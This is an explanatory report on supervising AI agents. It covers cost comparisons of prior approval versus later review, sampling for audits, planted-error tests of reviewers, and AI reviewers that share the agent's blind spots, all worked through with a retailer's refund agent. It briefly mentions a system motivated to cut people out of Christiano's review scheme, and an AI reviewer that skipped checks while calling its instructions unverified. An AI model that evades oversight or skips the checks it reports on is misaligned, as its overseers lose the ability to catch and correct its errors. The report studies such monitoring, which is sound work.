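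Undoing an action usually requires preparation. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback, and fewer still could undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment. When an agent acts, it has to record what its decision affected, or nobody will know what to reverse. For a refund, the record should include the payment reference, any replacement parcel and any loyalty points the retailer deducted.

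Shi and DiFranzo argue that organisations should judge an undo function by its consequences, because cancelling an agent's command does not remove data that someone has already copied. They recommend more evidence and more independent review before actions that are harder to repair. They also identify actions that can be paused. The retailer, for example, could hold each refund for 24 hours while a program checks the delivery date against the courier's. This could prevent some wrong refunds, but every customer would wait a day longer.

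Reversibility is a poor guide unless the reviewer also considers how serious the consequences could be. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Under Ghanem's conditions for L2, low reversibility is enough to require approval if there is time for it, so a clerk would have to approve every routine message from the refund agent. A retailer would probably require approval only for messages that could do serious damage, such as one that admits legal liability or contains another customer's address.

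### When people are too slow to intervene

Some decisions leave no time for approval. Ghanem mentions slowing a burst of login attempts that use stolen passwords and disconnecting a computer that is leaking data. He proposes letting the system act within limits on what it may do and auditing it afterwards, provided that the organisation can reverse its actions soon enough.

Surgery is a harder case because a surgeon often cannot reverse a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021), published by COCIR, a European association of medical technology companies, discusses a robot for eye surgery. It argues that taking the human out of the loop may be safer when an action needs great speed or accuracy. The surgeon may not see enough, understand the robot's state well enough or decide fast enough to intervene usefully. COCIR considers "continuous oversight and retrospective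 periodic review" the most effective supervision in this case. The reviews would examine how the robot had performed for individual patients or groups.

This is an industry position, not a rule from a standard. COCIR also argued that Europe needed no new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare. The passage appears in almost the same words in RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory affairs. The chapter illustrates automation complacency with a partly self-driving car whose driver, after 100,000 kilometres without an accident, may trust it too much to take over in time.

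Standards bodies have since used more cautious language. The International Organization for Standardization's final draft guide to machine learning in medical devices (ISO, 2025) recognises that a device may choose and carry out a treatment without direct user action, "but only with human oversight". The draft's introduction does not specify whether that oversight must happen during the treatment or can come afterwards.

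Robots of this kind are now in development. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have built one that can perform retinal surgery autonomously, according to ICT&health's *Autonomous robot takes a step towards high precision eye surgery* (2026). It is meant for a procedure in which a surgeon inserts an extremely thin needle into a blocked retinal vein.

Surgical robots can move too fast for safety to rely on a person's reflexes. A surgeon watching a screen will not stop a robot that moves a needle too far in a tenth of a second. But later review is not enough either. Reviewing 200 operations may reveal that the robot performs badly on one type of vein, which helps the next patient but not those already injured. Those patients depended on testing before the robot's release, mechanical limits to its movements, and the surgeon who judged it suitable for them.

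The argument must also consider operating without the robot. If surgeons working by hand injured 3 patients in 100 and the robot injured 1, using the robot could be right even though nobody can undo the injuries. If the rates were reversed, the robot's speed would not justify using it. Ghanem makes the same point about urgent security decisions, where the choice is between bounded autonomy and not automating. He also warns that his framework covers only software security. Physical systems would need separate treatment because their effects are often irreversible.

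COCIR also warns of skill loss, which could make it harder to return to operating by hand in a hospital that depends on the robot.

Speed is a weak reason to leave the refund agent's decisions to later review. A clerk needs only two minutes to check a refund, and a customer who waits an hour for a decision is mildly annoyed. The retailer's case for later review depends mainly on the cost of checking 10,000 refunds in advance.

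### What prior approval and later review cost

The following comparison is an illustration with invented figures and does not come from any published source. It counts the average cost per decision, including the cost of errors that people fail to stop or repair:

- Prior approval costs c1 + w + p(1 − d1)L.
- Later review costs s·c2 + pL(1 − s·d2·r).

The letters have these meanings:

- p is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, and L is the loss from a wrong one.
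- c1 and c2 are the costs of one review before and after the decision.
- w is the cost of making the customer wait.
- d1 and d2 are the shares of errors that reviewers catch in the decisions they examine, before and after.
- s is the review rate.
- r is the share of the loss that the retailer recovers when a later reviewer finds an error.

Under prior approval, the retailer pays for a review and a delay every time, and still loses L whenever the clerk misses an error. Under later review, it pays for only some reviews, but it reduces its loss from an error only when a reviewer opens the case (s), notices the error (d2) and gets some of the money back (r).

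Suppose the retailer has raised the agent's limit to $2,000. The agent gets 1 per cent of decisions wrong, and each error loses $500 on average. A review costs $2 whether it happens before or after the decision takes effect, and delaying a decision for review costs another $1. Clerks who review decisions beforehand catch 60 per cent of errors. Reviewers who work afterwards examine 20 per cent of decisions, catch 80 per cent of the errors in them and recover 90 per cent of the loss from each error they catch.

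Prior approval then costs $2 + $1 + 0.01 × 0.4 × $500, or $5.00 per decision. With later review, the reviews cost 0.2 × $2, or $0.40 per decision. The expected loss before any recovery is $5, and reviewers recover 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 14.4 per cent of it, which leaves $4.28 and brings the total to $4.68. For 10,000 decisions a month, later review saves $3,200.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

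| What changes | Prior approval | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.00 | $4.68 |
| The retailer recovers nothing (r = 0) | $5.00 | $5.40 |
| Waiting costs nothing (w = 0) | $4.00 | $4.68 |
| The agent is wrong in 2% of decisions | $7.00 | $8.96 |
| Clerks catch only 15% of errors in advance | $7.25 | $4.68 |
| A wrong decision costs $5,000 | $23.00 | $43.20 |
| A wrong decision costs $5,000 and clerks catch only 15% | $45.50 | $43.20 |

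Reversibility matters here, as Ghanem would expect. With these figures, later review is cheaper than prior approval only if the retailer recovers more than half of the loss from each error its reviewers find. Larger losses per error favour prior approval, because clerks stop 60 per cent of the losses while later reviewers recover only 14.4 per cent. At $5,000 per error, later review costs almost twice as much as prior approval.

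But the last row of the table shows that prior approval loses its advantage, even for large amounts, if the clerks approve nearly everything, as the planted errors at the retailer suggested they do. Ghanem hypothesises that when there are many actions, auditing a sample catches more errors than requiring approval for every action, but nobody has tested this directly. At this retailer, later reviewers find 20 per cent × 80 per cent = 16 per cent of all errors, so the hypothesis would hold here only if the clerks caught less than that.

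More thorough reviews can be hard to justify by this formula. A 40-minute review costs $40 if the reviewer is paid the same $1 a minute as the clerks. If the retailer reviewed 500 of its 10,000 decisions this thoroughly, later review would cost $6.82 per decision, which is more than prior approval.

The formula omits one of the main benefits of a thorough review, that the retailer can correct the faults it finds. If the mix-up of delivery dates causes half of the agent's errors, correcting the lookup reduces the error rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Later review then costs $2.54 per decision instead of $4.68, which saves $21,400 a month for as long as the correction works. Clerks who reject refunds in advance may discover the same fault, so this benefit favours later review only to the extent that its reviewers find more patterns than the clerks do.

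### When is a review worth its cost?

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) considers a narrower choice. When software reads a figure from an invoice or bank statement, an organisation can accept it immediately or have a person review it. Review has the lower expected cost only if the software's error rate exceeds the error rate after review by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. Lonkar derived this rule mathematically and did not test it on real documents.

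The refund example falls exactly on the boundary. The clerks' approval lowers the share of wrong decisions from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points. Review and waiting cost $3, which is 0.6 per cent of $500. Prior approval therefore costs the retailer $5.00 per decision, the same as paying every refund without any review. Lonkar's rule does not account for money that might be recovered later, so the retailer needs the longer comparison.

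The retailer can use the two comparisons to work out how likely an error must be before a clerk's approval of an individual refund is worthwhile. The figures below keep all other assumptions the same.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Approval is cheaper than no review above an error rate of | Approval is cheaper than later review above an error rate of |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10% | 11.4% |
| $500 | 1% | 1.14% |
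| $5,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% |

Lonkar concludes that one confidence threshold for every case is generally the wrong policy. An agent can pay a $50 refund if it is 97 per cent sure, but a clerk should see a $5,000 refund first, even if the agent is 99 per cent sure. Thresholds only work if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. Lonkar also warns that software can be well calibrated on individual words and still misjudge a whole document, so the retailer should test the agent's confidence in complete refund decisions.

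### What the averages leave out

The retailer does not know the agent's error rate when it makes this choice. If it checks 1,000 refunds carefully and finds ten errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. That range includes 1.14 per cent, the point at which the other arrangement becomes cheaper, so the apparent saving of 32 cents per decision is too small to justify choosing either one. An update to the agent's model could also change the rate the following week.

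For large refunds the retailer needs far more evidence. Lonkar calculates that it would need about 2,995 cases without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. The retailer receives only 100 requests a month for more than $2,000, so collecting that many would take two and a half years. Lonkar adds that more cases are needed if they are related. For example, 500 refunds from one sale with the same returns policy provide less evidence than 500 unrelated ones.

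Rare disasters are harder to account for, because they add to the average loss even if none has happened yet. Suppose one decision in a million leads the agent to expose thousands of customers' bank details, at a cost of $5 million. This adds $5 to the expected cost of each decision, as much as all the wrong refunds. The retailer makes 120,000 decisions a year, so there is an 89 per cent chance that its first year passes without such an incident. If it does, a manager who estimates L from that year's records will leave out this $5.

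Even if the estimate is correct, losing $5 million in one day is worse than losing it over several years, because the retailer might not survive the sudden loss. Lonkar proves that a system can have a better weighted average than another and still be worse on the measure that matters most. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each critical type of error, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. The bank details are easier to protect. If the payment software stores them and the agent can only request refunds to the original card, the agent has no bank details to expose.

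The formula's result also depends on whose losses count. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses the money and the retailer keeps it. Suppose half of the agent's errors are wrongful refusals that each cost a customer $500. If the retailer counts only its own losses, later review looks much better, at $2.54 per decision compared with $4.00 for prior approval.

When customers' losses are included, prior approval again costs $5.00. If the retailer never repays the refused customers, later review costs $5.04, because it recovers money only from the errors that hurt the retailer. Prior approval is now cheaper, even though the agent's behavior has not changed. Customers may also have claims that comparing average costs cannot settle, such as a claim to a reason for the refusal.

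### Not automating

Later review may cost less than prior approval even when neither is good enough. In the last row of the first cost table, where clerks catch few errors and each error costs $5,000, later review costs less but still comes to $43.20 per decision, which is a reason to doubt whether the agent should handle these requests.

Suppose an employee who decides a refund from the order records, without the agent, takes five minutes and is wrong in 0.2 per cent of cases. At $1 a minute plus $1 for waiting, each decision costs $7.00 on average when an error costs $500, which is more than either arrangement with the agent. When an error costs $5,000, the average is $16.00, compared with $23.00 for prior approval, even with clerks who catch 60 per cent of the errors. The retailer should then leave the largest refunds to its employees and let the agent decide the small ones.

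Refusing to automate also carries risks. Ghanem cites the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which prohibited human involvement. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. An organisation that insisted on approving every step of such a search would find fewer flaws or find them later, and attackers might find them first. Ghanem allows full autonomy for some of this testing, as long as it runs in isolation and people sort through the results.

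In Lonkar's scheme, an organisation sets its limits for critical errors and its capacity for human review, then looks for a confidence threshold that satisfies both. If none does, the system does not qualify for autonomous processing, and the organisation must not loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors. The organisation can use a cost or quality score to rank only the systems that meet the limits.

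The order matters most when the cheapest arrangement harms someone else. Suppose the retailer lets its agent close accounts that it suspects of fraud and keep their balances. Each wrong closure brings the retailer money, so reviewing closures later, or never, will look cheap in its accounts. But the customer may need the balance for rent, and a repayment two months later will not prevent an eviction. Ghanem's rule calls for a person's approval whenever severe harm is possible and there is time to get approval. The retailer has time because it can freeze the balance for a day while a clerk looks at the case.

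## How many decisions must be reviewed, and which?

If the retailer leaves refunds to later review, it has to decide how many of the 10,000 to review each month. The cost comparison assumed a review rate of 20 per cent, but reviewers may find faults slowly at a rate that keeps costs down. How quickly they find faults depends on the review rate, s, and the catch rate, d, which is the share of errors in the reviewed decisions that reviewers recognise.

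### How long random review takes to find a fault

Suppose reviewers pick decisions at random. They find a faulty decision only if they open it, with probability s, and recognise the error, with probability d, so they find each one with probability s·d. If the chance of finding one faulty decision is independent of whether others were found, the expected number of faulty decisions up to and including the first one found is 1/(s·d), just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six.

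With a review rate of 20 per cent and a catch rate of 80 per cent, s·d is 0.16 and the average is 6.25 faulty decisions. With a review rate of 5 per cent and the same catch rate, the average rises to 25. The fault's frequency is not in the formula, so it affects only how long those decisions take to accumulate.

| The fault affects | Faulty decisions a month | Average time to discovery, s = 20% | Average time to discovery, s = 5% |
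|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decision in 100 | 100 | 2 days | 7 to 8 days |
| 1 in 200 (the mix-up of delivery dates) | 50 | 4 days | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 6 months | 25 months |

If every faulty decision costs the same, the average loss before discovery does not depend on how often they occur either. Twenty-five wrong refunds of $180 cost $4,500, whether the agent pays them in a week or over two years. The retailer can probably tolerate that loss, but not 25 decisions that each expose a customer's bank details.

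Outcomes vary widely around these averages. The chance that k faulty decisions all go unnoticed is (1 − s·d)^k. At a review rate of 5 per cent, there is about a one in 20 chance that 73 faulty decisions pass before reviewers find one. The rarest fault in the table would take six years to produce that many.

The table also assumes that reviewers open each case on the day of the decision. If they work three weeks behind, every figure grows by three weeks. For the fault that affects 1 decision in 100, clearing that backlog would save far more time than raising the review rate from 5 to 20 per cent. For the rarest fault, clearing the backlog would save only three weeks, while the higher rate would save 19 months.

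An average catch rate can mislead too. Reviewers might catch 80 per cent of errors because they always recognise four kinds of fault and never recognise a fifth. They would then miss the fifth kind however many decisions they reviewed. Reviewers' skill can also greatly affect how many cases need review. When *READY or Not* (2026), a study of business agents that refer some cases to people, lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent, the average share of cases that people had to review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76 per cent.

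AI companies review much smaller shares of their own agents' work by hand. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's reports that its staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week. That is at most about one in a million of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. If those 50 were a random sample of all transcripts and staff caught 80 per cent of the errors in them, staff would miss an average of 1.25 million faulty transcripts for each one they found. Review at this rate can work only if the monitors select the right transcripts.

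### What a clean record proves

Reviewers will often find no errors, and the retailer may then conclude that the agent no longer needs much checking. The more decisions reviewers have checked without finding an error, the stronger the support for that conclusion.

Suppose the agent gets a share q of its decisions wrong and reviewers recognise every error. The chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − q)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, and it is lower for any higher error rate. If reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen decisions, the retailer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

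A claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent requires 300 reviews that find no errors. Lonkar calculated that a claim of below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000, which would take six months at 500 reviews a month. A single error among the 3,000 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 0.16 per cent.

A clean record is much weaker evidence when reviewers miss many errors, because the bound on the error rate rises to about 3/(n·d), where n is the number of decisions reviewed and d is the share of errors reviewers catch. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors need 3,750 clean reviews to support a bound of 0.1 per cent. Reviewers who catch 15 per cent, like the clerks in the earlier test, need 20,000.

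*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the rule to claims that AI work needs no review. In the experiment, an AI model drafted short financial briefs from companies' official filings, and a program compared every figure with the filings. Checking a whole brief took the equivalent of 27 minutes and a missed error wasted the equivalent of 600, so checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contained an error. About 67 briefs without an error would be enough to show that the rate was lower. The model made no errors in 140 briefs, which puts an upper limit of 2.1 per cent on its error rate, and Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped at these stakes.

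He acknowledges that this calculation is generous, because the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. If briefs from the same set tend to be right or wrong together, the evidence is closer to 20 independent cases. With no errors in 20 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, which is too high to justify skipping the review.

A clean record also applies only to similar cases and to the version of the agent that produced it. Five hundred clean reviews in October are weak evidence of how the agent will perform in January if Christmas orders more often arrive in two parcels. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical guarantees for agents on multi-step tasks, warns that such guarantees rest on assumptions that the audits do not test.

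### Choosing which decisions to open

Finding rare faults by random review takes many reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI developers to test whether they understand work that AI did for them. If 25 per cent of the developers' projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits, so the paper recommends using signs of risk to choose what to audit when failures are uncommon. For the same chance of finding a fault that affects one refund in 10,000, the retailer would need about 46,000 random reviews, even with reviewers who never miss an error.

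The simplest such sign is the size of the refund. Suppose the agent may pay refunds of up to $2,000, and decides 8,500 requests for $200 or less and 1,400 for more than that. The larger refunds average $600 and the smaller ones $80. The retailer can review 500 decisions a month, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors.

| How the retailer spends 500 reviews | Average loss before discovery, fault in large refunds | Average loss before discovery, fault in small refunds |
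|---|---|---|
| The same rate for all, about 5% | about $15,000 | about $2,000 |
| 350 large refunds (25%) and 150 small ones (1.8%) | $3,000 | about $5,700 |

Weighting the sample by amount cuts the larger loss by four fifths, but a fault in small refunds takes almost three times as long to find. The retailer must also correct for the weighting when it estimates the agent's error rate. If reviewers find seven errors among the 350 large refunds and one among the 150 small ones, the uncorrected rate is 8 in 500, or 1.6 per cent. But each small refund in the sample represents about 57 small refunds and each large one represents four large ones, so the corrected rate is about 0.9 per cent.

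Automated flags can direct reviewers to errors much more precisely than random sampling can. Suppose a monitor flags 300 of the month's 10,000 decisions, and these include 35 of the 50 wrong refunds. Reviewers who open all 300 and catch 80 per cent of errors will find 28. In a random sample of 300, they would find about one.

The difficulty is that the retailer learns nothing about the 15 wrong refunds the monitor missed. Most flags depend on a theory of what errors look like, and errors that do not fit the theory stay out of the reviewers' sight:

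- A monitor may flag the decisions that the agent is least certain about. The agent may be quite certain that the cable's delivery date is the right one.
- It may flag decisions on which two AI models disagree. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, found that combining several models substantially reduced the number of errors that went unchecked. But they also point out that models can agree and all be wrong, in which case nobody reviews the answer.
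- Complaints are useful for wrongly refused refunds. A customer who receives $180 by mistake seldom complains.

Part of the sample therefore has to be random. For example, *TensorBound* (2026), a study of a type of software failure, used an initial filter to discard irrelevant reports. People then checked a sample of 600 discarded reports, without seeing the filter's decisions, and found four that the filter should have kept. From these, the study estimates that the filter missed 45 in all, compared with 264 genuine failures among the reports it passed. Without the sample there would have been no estimate, though with only four found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to more than 100.

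If the retailer spends its remaining 200 reviews on randomly chosen decisions that the monitor did not flag, it will review about 2 per cent of them and find an error the monitor missed about once every four months. If it found none in a whole year, it could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the monitor misses no more than about 15 errors a month. This is slow, but only the random reviews can show whether the monitor is getting worse. Bodkin and colleagues would not let auditors drop a randomly selected audit, even if the work looked sound. The same rule would stop the retailer's reviewers from skipping refunds that look dull.

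The retailer can also use a small part of its budget to test a new way of choosing cases. Tao and Jiang (2026) tried this in *PAIRAUDIT* with software that detects attacks on computer networks. Reviewers could inspect 10 per cent of cases, normally those the detector was least certain about. A second method proposed replacing up to a third of these with cases whose predictions were unusual given those for connected devices. Reviewers first checked random pairs, each made up of a proposed case and the case it would replace. They made the remaining replacements only if the proposed cases contained more errors. Across the four main tests, this corrected more errors on average than reviewing uncertain cases alone, and the comparison used about 5 per cent of the budget.

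### Letting the system predict the reviewer

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different use for a small random sample. In his scheme, which Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes, a person's judgement governs every decision though they see almost none of them.

Each time the system needs a judgement, it predicts what a person would say if asked, and acts on that prediction. With a small probability, say 0.001 per cent, it also sends the case to the person, who may answer long after the decision.

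In the headphones case, the refund agent would predict what a careful reviewer would decide after reading the whole file. Because the agent does not wait for the answer, the reviewer can spend 40 minutes on a case, and several people could deliberate together. Christiano wants this mainly because nobody can write down every objection in advance. The refund policy may not mention a customer who was in hospital when their parcel arrived, but a system that predicts people well would predict that a reviewer would make an exception.

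The scheme depends on several assumptions. The system must not be able to predict the coin flip. If it could tell which cases a person would see, it would need to make accurate predictions only for those. The reviewer must also see the relevant facts. A reviewer who sees only the cable's delivery date will approve the refund, and the agent will correctly predict this.

The probability of review cannot fall to zero either. Christiano argues that people who are never consulted forget how to do the job, and that the system needs real answers to learn from. At 0.001 per cent, the retailer's reviewers would see one refund every ten months. That might be enough if the system already understands people well, or if thousands of retailers share their reviewers' answers. A weaker system would need to consult people regularly.

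Christiano accepts that a weak predictor will make mistakes a person would have caught. He suggests testing whether the system or a person is better at predicting the result of long deliberation. The retailer could have a panel decide 200 old cases slowly, then compare the panel's decisions with the agent's predictions and the clerks' two-minute judgements. If the agent came closer than the clerks to the panel's decisions, the case for having clerks approve each refund would be much weaker.

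However, consulting people this rarely is almost useless for finding faults. If people reviewed 0.001 per cent of decisions and caught 80 per cent of the faults in them, 125,000 faulty decisions would pass on average before a person found one. The retailer would still need ordinary random reviews to learn whether the predictions were any good. Christiano also notes that a system motivated to cut people out would have many opportunities to do so, and that his scheme does not remove this danger.

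### Testing the reviewers

All these calculations need a value for the catch rate, d. The retailer cannot work it out from the errors its reviewers find, because it does not know how many they missed. It can estimate d by planting invented refunds among the cases that reviewers open, much as it planted errors to test its clerks. If reviewers recognise 80 of 100 planted errors, d is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. If the same reviewers find four real errors in 500 decisions, the best estimate of the agent's error rate is 1 per cent, rather than the 0.8 per cent they found.

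Pistillo and colleagues cite two US precedents. Airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must test samples whose results only the assessor knows, or face sanctions.

A tester can check the whole arrangement by planting errors among the agent's decisions before the monitor sorts them. Suppose the tester plants 100 errors, the monitor flags 70, and reviewers recognise 56 of those. Random review of 2 per cent of the unflagged decisions will probably find one or none of the 30 errors the monitor missed. The retailer therefore finds only about 56 per cent of the errors, although its reviewers catch 80 per cent of those they see.

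AI companies have published little about this combined rate. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with artificial records of harmful behaviour, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at either company.

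Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, because people may check harder when they suspect a test and invented errors may be easier to notice. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested automated reviewers of scientific papers and found that all of them did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Human raters examined a sample of 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34 per cent did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences.

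The kind of error planted also matters. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer caught 89 per cent of planted errors that used another company's figures, but only 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds. The retailer should therefore copy errors its agent has made, such as the mix-up of dates. It should also plant them sparingly. Adding 25 errors to a sample of 500 with two or three real ones makes errors about ten times as common as usual, and people often miss rare items in visual searches, so reviewers may catch more errors in the test than in their ordinary work. Some planting may still be worth continuing, since Ghanem recommends it to keep reviewers in the habit of checking.

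### When the reviewer is another AI

An AI reviewer can review every decision, so s is 100 per cent. Even if it caught only half of all errors, the formula suggests it would find a fault after two faulty decisions on average. But this assumes the reviewer is equally likely to catch any error, and an AI reviewer may consistently miss the errors the agent tends to make.

Ghanem's ratio of observed to expected joint failures measures this. In the following example, both the agent and the AI reviewer have trouble with orders that arrive in two parcels.

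| Orders | Requests | Agent's errors | Share of errors the reviewer misses | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel | 9,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Two parcels | 1,000 | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | | 25 |

If a tester plants errors evenly across all requests, the reviewer will miss 15 per cent of them (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%). The retailer would therefore expect the reviewer to miss 7.5 of the agent's 50 errors. The reviewer actually misses half of them, 25, so the ratio is 25/7.5, or 3.3.

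Different systems can make the same errors even when they don't share a model. Ghanem cites an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because some cases are hard for everyone. He argues that using one model to both make and review decisions worsens the problem, since a model tends to overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make. Evidence from pairs of AI systems supports this, though Ghanem has not measured the ratio himself.

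One possible remedy is to show the model its work as if it were someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) looked at errors that models could correct when they came from an outside source, and found that models failed to correct, on average, 64.5 per cent of the same errors in their own output. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by an AI model. However, the same model did not do significantly better when it reviewed them in a new session than when it reviewed them in the original session.

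Adding a review by a different model may help more than repeating a review with the same one. In Song's experiment, two reviews by the original model found 42.7 per cent of the planted errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a leading model from another company raised this to 56.7 per cent. But the second model may simply have been better at reviewing, because two reviews by it alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original.

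A reviewer model bought from a different company may still make the same errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of fault, and again whenever either model changes. He also prefers checks that do not use a learned model, such as the comparison with the courier's records, although that comparison will not reveal a faulty rule about which customers deserve an exception.

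An automated reviewer can also check too little when it is told to expect few errors. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3 per cent of the briefs contained an error, when the true rate was 30 per cent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When he gave it the true rate, it looked something up every time and no wrong figures got through. Telling it to treat the 3 per cent as unverified hardly helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews it described that rate as unverified and then checked nothing. The retailer should therefore keep the agent's good record out of the reviewer's instructions. It should also log what the reviewer looks up, because every wrong figure missed in this test came from a review that never opened the line that would have revealed the error.

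## How could supervision be scaled to autonomy?

If the retailer raises its agent's limit from $200 to $2,000, clerks stop approving 1,400 refunds a month, and another form of supervision has to replace their approval. The retailer could decide in advance what supervision each level of autonomy requires, such as a higher review rate or a person on call who can halt the agent. It would then know what to do when the agent's record, model or tasks change.

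### Autonomy and stakes

If supervision were scaled to autonomy alone, people would spend much of their time supervising harmless systems, because a highly autonomous system can pose little risk. In Anthropic's study of deployed agents, meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, according to notes in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. A reminder service probably needs little more than a log, an off switch and a contact for complaints.

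*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) classifies AI systems by both autonomy and "agency", meaning what a system can perceive and affect. Its five levels of agency run from reasoning about supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard can run almost unattended, because it cannot change any official record. Safin and Balta would restrict what an agent can do as its autonomy rises, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. They sketch this trade-off as a set of curves but do not measure it.

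The retailer can therefore reduce the stakes instead of adding reviewers, for example by holding each refund overnight before the bank sends it. Safin and Balta call this "write staging". It helps because it makes the refund itself easier to reverse, which a clerk's approval does not do.

### Scores, thresholds and classes of action

A single score is easy to write into a rule, but it can hide what has changed. Suppose the retailer raises the limit to $400 but also confines the agent to electronics. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats such a change as a sideways move, because the agent's authority has grown in one respect and shrunk in another.

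Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, propose assessing AI systems on three dimensions: who makes the decision, how far the system runs without intervention, and who is responsible for the outcome. They compare a program that flags possible fraud for a person to review with one that declines transactions on its own. Both may run unattended all day, but the second has more authority and needs stronger safeguards. Scores on separate dimensions can still be combined to reach a single decision, as when doctors combine height and weight into the body mass index and apply cut-offs at 25 and 30.

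Some duties, such as having someone who can halt the retailer's agent at night, need a threshold because they can't be introduced gradually. A review rate can rise smoothly with the amount at stake. Engin and Hand want people to adjust thresholds as systems change, as lenders do with credit score cutoffs when the economy shifts, but they warn that changing rules too often creates confusion and means reacting to noise. The retailer would mostly be reacting to chance if it moved its limit every week after two or three errors.

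Giving the whole system one rating works badly when its actions differ in risk. If the retailer rates its agent by its most dangerous action, clerks will have to approve $10 refunds. Rating it by its typical action may let an account closure go through without a check. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also give each class of action its own degree of autonomy, based on what approval costs.

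### Which share of decisions should people approve?

Darapaneni and colleagues' model has four quantities:

- a is the share of actions that the agent takes without a person's review.
- c is the cost of reviewing one action.
- h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action.
- β is a propagation factor. It expresses how much worse the harm becomes when errors spread through other actions that nobody reviewed.

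The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa).

The first part is the cost of reviews, which falls as the agent does more alone. The second is the harm, which rises faster and faster if β is above zero. When a increases slightly, the total cost changes at the rate −c + h + 2βha. The cost is lowest where that rate is zero, which gives

a* = (c − h) / (2βh).

This answer lies between 0 and 1 only if harm (h) is lower than the cost of a review (c) and higher than c/(1 + 2β). If harm is above that range, people should review everything, and if it is below, they should review nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues state only the upper limit and conclude that full autonomy is not optimal once errors spread. By their own formula, it is optimal when harm is below the lower limit, which is a quarter of the cost of a review at their value of β = 1.5.

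| Harm as a share of review cost (h/c) | Best share without review (β = 1.5) | People review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 (the formula gives 1.33) | nothing |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 or more | 0 | everything |

Darapaneni and colleagues give a value of 0.78 for their example of a low-stakes agent. They describe the agent's harm as a third of the review cost, but that ratio gives 0.67, and 0.78 requires a ratio of 0.3.

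The refund agent fits that example. Under the $200 limit it makes one error in 200, and if each error costs $180, the expected harm is $0.90 per decision. A review costs $2 and the delay another $1, so the ratio of expected harm to the cost of approval is 0.3. With β = 1.5, the average total cost is lowest, at $2.18 per decision, when clerks approve about 2,200 of the 10,000 requests. It is $3.00 if they approve every request and $2.25 if they approve none. The cost changes little near the minimum. If the agent decided 67% of requests alone instead of 78%, the average would rise by only two cents, so the retailer gains little from calculating the share precisely.

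The value of β matters more, and nobody has measured it. If β is below about 1.17, the retailer should not require clerks to approve anything. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that they have not estimated any of the parameters, and suggest that readers start by logging a week of an agent's actions. A week of refunds would contain about 12 errors, which is probably too few to show how errors spread.

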